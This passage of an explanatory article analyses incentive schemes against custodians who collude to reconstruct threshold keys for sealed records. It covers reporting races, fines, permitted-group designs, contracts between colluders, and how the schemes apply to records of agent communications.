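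The scheme can't help if one person controls enough shares to recover the secret, since that person has no accomplice who could report them. Gong and colleagues add that colluders might use methods other than multiparty computation, and that legitimate recovery is slow because it needs the same hashing. The scheme also rebuilds the secret, which a sealed-record panel should never do with its private key. Kelkar and colleagues mention separate research on threshold decryption in which an improper decryption leaves at least one colluder with proof of it. That approach would suit these panels better.

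### The reporting race

Gong and colleagues assume nothing about how custodians collude except that the colluders learn something about the secret that would be hard to guess. The first custodian to prove such knowledge gets a reward, and all the others pay a fine. The idea comes from *More is Merrier* (2022), by Gong, Henry, Psomas and Kate, which applied it to servers that answer database lookups without learning which entry the user wants. Those servers can also collude over hidden channels.

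Let V be each colluder's gain, F the fine, R the reward and S the fee that a custodian earns for serving honestly. When two colluders race to report, the slower one wins at most half the time. Collusion is then worth at most V + ½(R + S) − ½F to that custodian, compared with S for staying out. The slower custodian stays out if

½(F + S − R) > V

Suppose three custodians of a 3-of-5 panel could sell records for $240,000, or $80,000 each. With a reward of $10,000 and a fee of $5,000, the fine must exceed $165,000. The table uses a fine of $180,000. It assumes that a third colluder doesn't care about money and stays silent, which leaves custodians A and B to decide whether to report:

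| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | Each gains $85,000 | A loses $100,000, B gains $95,000 |
| A reports | A gains $95,000, B loses $100,000 | Each loses $2,500 on average |

A and B are each better off reporting, whatever the other does. Each can therefore expect to lose $2,500 by colluding, whereas honest service would earn them $5,000. If A has a faster connection and wins 70% of the races to report, A can expect to gain $36,500 and B to lose $41,500. B then refuses to take part, which leaves the colluders one share short.

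Colluders report one another to avoid the fine more than to earn the reward. A larger reward makes it more attractive to collude and then confess, so it requires a larger fine.

A race can also lead to false reports. Under Gong and colleagues' scheme, anyone whose report is wrong pays a fine, which discourages guessing. Custodians who already know part of the secret could claim that they learned it through collusion, so the dealer mixes shares of a random decoy with the real shares. A reporter has to say which shares the colluders used, and someone who hasn't colluded can't tell the decoy from the real secret. The dealer might also team up with one custodian to collect the reward, so the fees for the other custodians must total more than the reward. In the example, those fees total $20,000.

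The judge can be a program on a blockchain. The accused then have a period, probably several weeks, to prove the report false, and any who don't respond count as colluders. A university archive that closes for the summer could lose $180,000 by failing to respond. A report also makes the reporter's share public, so the panel should replace its shares afterwards.

The result holds for a known number of secrets. Gong and colleagues add a second condition for custodians who may work together indefinitely, meant to make reporting more profitable than a lasting conspiracy. It requires a large reward relative to the fine, while the first condition requires a small one. Adding the two inequalities shows that no positive amounts satisfy both, so a panel that relies on the race to report should have a fixed end date.

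### How colluders can frame an innocent custodian

Everyone except the first reporter pays the fine, including custodians who did nothing. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 of a flat 3-of-7 panel collude to open the records and custodian 1 reports it. Custodians 2 and 3 pay the fine, and so do custodians 4 to 7, who took no part.

If at least two of the three colluders care about money, the race should prevent this. But custodians 2 and 3 may be malicious, meaning they will accept a loss to do harm. They might want to ruin the trust company, for example. Custodian 1 can then collude with them, report first and keep both the gain and the reward. In general, the race works with up to t − 2 malicious custodians. With t − 1, it no longer deters collusion and can lead to fines for n − t innocent custodians, or four on this panel.

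Asking reporters to name the guilty doesn't solve the problem, because any three shares produce the same key, and the key doesn't show whose shares were used. Custodians 1 and 2 could collude with custodian 3 and blame custodian 7.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in their model, no scheme for a flat threshold can both deter collusion and guarantee that innocent custodians never lose money. The argument for a 3-of-7 panel goes like this:

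1. In one case, custodians 1 and 2 collude with custodian 3. In another, they collude with custodian 4.
2. If custodians 3 and 4 both stay silent, the judge gets the same reports in both cases. Fining either of them might punish an innocent custodian, so both escape.
3. To deter collusion, the scheme must then make custodian 1 or 2 lose money. Whichever of them expects to lose won't report.
4. The same reasoning then applies to the other one, so nobody reports.

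### Rules that identify the whole group

The proof depends on custodians being interchangeable. Gong and colleagues therefore consider opening rules under which a few reporters identify everyone else in their group. One of their examples has seven custodians, and only these seven groups of three can open a record:

| Group | Custodians |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 6, 7 |
| D | 2, 5, 6 |
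| E | 3, 4, 6 |
| F | 3, 5, 7 |
| G | 2, 4, 7 |

Every pair of custodians appears in exactly one group, so if custodians 2 and 4 prove that they know the secret, the third colluder should be custodian 7.

This inference can go wrong when several groups collude at once. If custodians 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 collude, groups B and E can both open the record. If custodians 1 and 3 report first, their reports point to group A and incriminate custodian 2, who is innocent. Gong and colleagues therefore add rules for extra reports. With exactly two reports, the judge fines the third member of the group. With three or more, the judge fines the last reporter who doesn't complete a group with other reporters, or the last to report if every reporter completes a group.

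Their example shows how these rules discourage extra reports. Everyone except custodian 2 has colluded, and custodians 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are ready to report.

- If custodian 7 reports too, everyone completes a group and custodian 7 is last, so it pays. It stays silent.
- Custodian 6 would then be last, so it stays silent for the same reason.
- Without custodian 6, custodian 3 doesn't complete a group and would pay. It stays silent too.
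- Custodians 1 and 4 report. Custodian 5 pays if it reports, because it is last, and pays if it doesn't, because it is the third member of group B.

Custodian 5 can foresee this, so it has no reason to join custodians 1 and 4. With the earlier amounts, the fine needs to exceed only $120,000, because the colluder least likely to report first among the three loses the race to report at least two-thirds of the time.

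The price is a panel that is easier to block. The last two rows below use the earlier estimates of a 5% chance that a share is misused and a 10% chance that it is missing:

| | Race on a flat 3-of-7 panel | Seven permitted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious custodians it can tolerate and still deter collusion | 1 | 0 |
| Malicious custodians it can tolerate without fining the innocent | 1 | 2 |
| Innocent custodians at risk if two are malicious | 4 | 0 |
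| Fewest absences that can block an opening | 5 | 3 |
| Lock-out | 0.02% | 0.68% |
| Improper opening | 0.38% | 0.09% |

Three missing custodians block every opening only if they form one of the seven groups. Of the 35 possible sets of three, 7 do so, but this still makes a lock-out almost 40 times as likely. The zero in the first row is a more serious weakness, because it means a single custodian willing to lose money removes the guarantee that the scheme deters collusion. In general, if r reporters identify a group, the scheme deters collusion when up to t − 1 − r custodians are malicious, and protects the innocent when up to t − 1 are.

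A flat 4-of-7 panel has a lower risk of both kinds of failure than the seven groups, at 0.27% for lock-out and 0.02% for improper opening, and a race on that panel tolerates two malicious custodians. The seven groups are therefore worth using only if protecting innocent custodians from fines matters more than everything else, which could be the case if no reputable institution will join without this protection.

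Larger panels can tolerate some malicious custodians. With 13 custodians and 13 permitted groups of four, the scheme deters collusion even if one custodian is malicious, and two reporters are still enough to identify the group. But four absences can be enough to block an opening, whereas blocking one under a flat 4-of-13 rule takes ten. Most larger rules of this kind also need bigger shares, while the seven-custodian rule needs only one ordinary-sized share per custodian.

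### When colluders sign their own contract

In the reporting race, nothing binds the colluders to one another. But they can put up deposits of their own to punish anyone who reports. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and give the example of a blockchain contract that destroys every colluder's deposit if anyone reports.

There is a proof that no reporting scheme can withstand a large enough contract among the colluders. Suppose five custodians have each deposited $200,000 with the panel. A reporter can gain at most the other four deposits, or $800,000. If the contract would destroy $800,000 of the reporter's money, reporting doesn't pay. This is true even if reports are anonymous and even if they identify every colluder. The contract also costs the colluders little if everyone keeps quiet, because they get their money back.

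The colluders do have to raise the money, and a panel can increase the amount they need. In Kelkar and colleagues' scheme, a lone reporter receives every custodian's deposit. If two or more reports arrive, the scheme destroys all the deposits and pays no reward. With each deposit slightly more than V + γ, where V is again each colluder's gain and γ is an extra amount, the scheme withstands any contract that holds up to (t − 1) × γ from each colluder.

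On a 3-of-5 panel with V at $80,000 and γ at $120,000, each custodian deposits just over $200,000. When one of three colluders reports, the other two have each gained $80,000 and lost just over $200,000, so each is just over $120,000 worse off. To make collusion safe for them, the contract would have to take more than $240,000 from the reporter and give it to them, which it can't do if it holds only $240,000 per colluder.

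The protection grows with the number of custodians who must agree. If opening a record required 1,000 custodians, an extra $1,000 deposit from each would protect against contracts of almost $1 million per colluder. On a 3-of-5 panel, the same extra deposit would protect against contracts of only $2,000 per colluder. The scheme also takes the deposits of the two custodians who weren't involved in the collusion, so honest members of this panel risk losing $200,000 each.

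Kelkar and colleagues find one case in which the size of the contract doesn't matter. In this case, custodians serve for years, their customers come and go, and a customer who receives secret help can prove it. Because the panel keeps the custodians' deposits indefinitely, a customer could wait to get their own money back from the colluders and then report them. To prevent this, the colluders would have to hold the customer's money indefinitely, which few customers would accept. A sealed-record panel could try to copy the idea by publishing a log of authorized openings and paying any buyer who proves that an unlogged one took place.

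### Where the models disagree

Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, compares *More is Merrier*, the later reporting race and Kelkar and colleagues' work. Gong helped write the first two. The main differences are:

| | The two reporting races | Kelkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious custodians | Allowed, up to a limit | Not considered |
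| What can bind colluders | Nothing, or complete trust | A contract with penalties |
| Where proof comes from | A general method that allows for earlier knowledge of the secret | Mostly assumed to exist |
| What defeats the scheme | Colluders who trust one another completely | Contracts with unlimited penalties |

The models therefore cover different dangers, and a scheme that is safe in one can fail in the other. A contract between colluders can defeat the race, and Kelkar and colleagues' analysis does not cover malicious custodians.

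Colluders who trust each other completely are harder to split up than colluders bound by a contract, because they don't need penalties to keep them from betraying each other. According to Gong, a scheme can only limit the number of such colluders, and only if the secret loses value as more people learn it. A ceiling price may be such a secret, since a supplier would pay less for it if competitors also had it. If three nonprofits are run by old friends, the only good remedy is to leave at least one of them off the panel.

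### Applying these schemes to agent records

Reporting schemes need a fact that only colluders could know. The content of a record isn't such a fact, because the manufacturer and the supplier both know what their agents said to each other, and either could use it to "prove" that the panel had opened the record when it hadn't. Anyone reporting collusion therefore has to prove that they know a key, but neither of the available keys is ideal.

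One option is to base a report on the fresh key that encrypts a single record, but if the manufacturer's software generated that key, the manufacturer may have kept a copy. Kelkar and colleagues leave a similar problem unsolved for cryptocurrency wallets, where an owner who still has the key could pass it to one custodian and split the reward. The other option is to base a report on the panel's private key, but this would catch only colluders who rebuilt the whole key, and threshold decryption lets them open records without rebuilding it.

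The panel could adapt the decoys from the reporting race. A neutral tester would seal dummy orders among the real ones. Anyone who proved they knew a dummy's fresh key must have opened the dummy improperly or received the key from someone who had. If one order in ten is a dummy, colluders who open 24 at random have a 92% chance of opening at least one dummy. If they want only one order, the chance is at most 10%. The manufacturer knows which orders are real, so it could tell its accomplices which ones to avoid. The tester knows the dummy keys and could frame the whole panel, so it should have no key share and no claim to a reward.

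Public bodies fit these schemes poorly. A court or regulator may be barred from accepting a reward, but this matters little because colluders report mainly to avoid the fine. The larger problem is that a public body that faces no fine has no reason to report. The companies should therefore count each public body toward the limit on malicious custodians, however honest it seems. A 3-of-5 panel can then include one public body, but no one else whom money doesn't influence.

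Hacked custodians are the hardest case, because a key that a thief assembled from three stolen shares looks the same as one that three custodians sold. If someone reports the stolen key, honest custodians pay the fine. With a 5% chance of theft per share and a fine of $180,000, a custodian on a 3-of-5 panel can expect to lose up to about $210 if thefts are independent. If there is also a 1% chance of one break-in that exposes every share, the figure rises to about $2,000. A $5,000 fee covers that on average, but a single fine might bankrupt a small archive.

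The contract could reduce the fine for a custodian who discloses a break-in before anyone reports collusion. That would give honest custodians a reason to report break-ins early, but colluders could stage one as cover. The log of an attested device would be better evidence that a custodian wasn't involved. If the log shows an unauthorized use, someone still has to find out whether the custodian or an intruder used the device.
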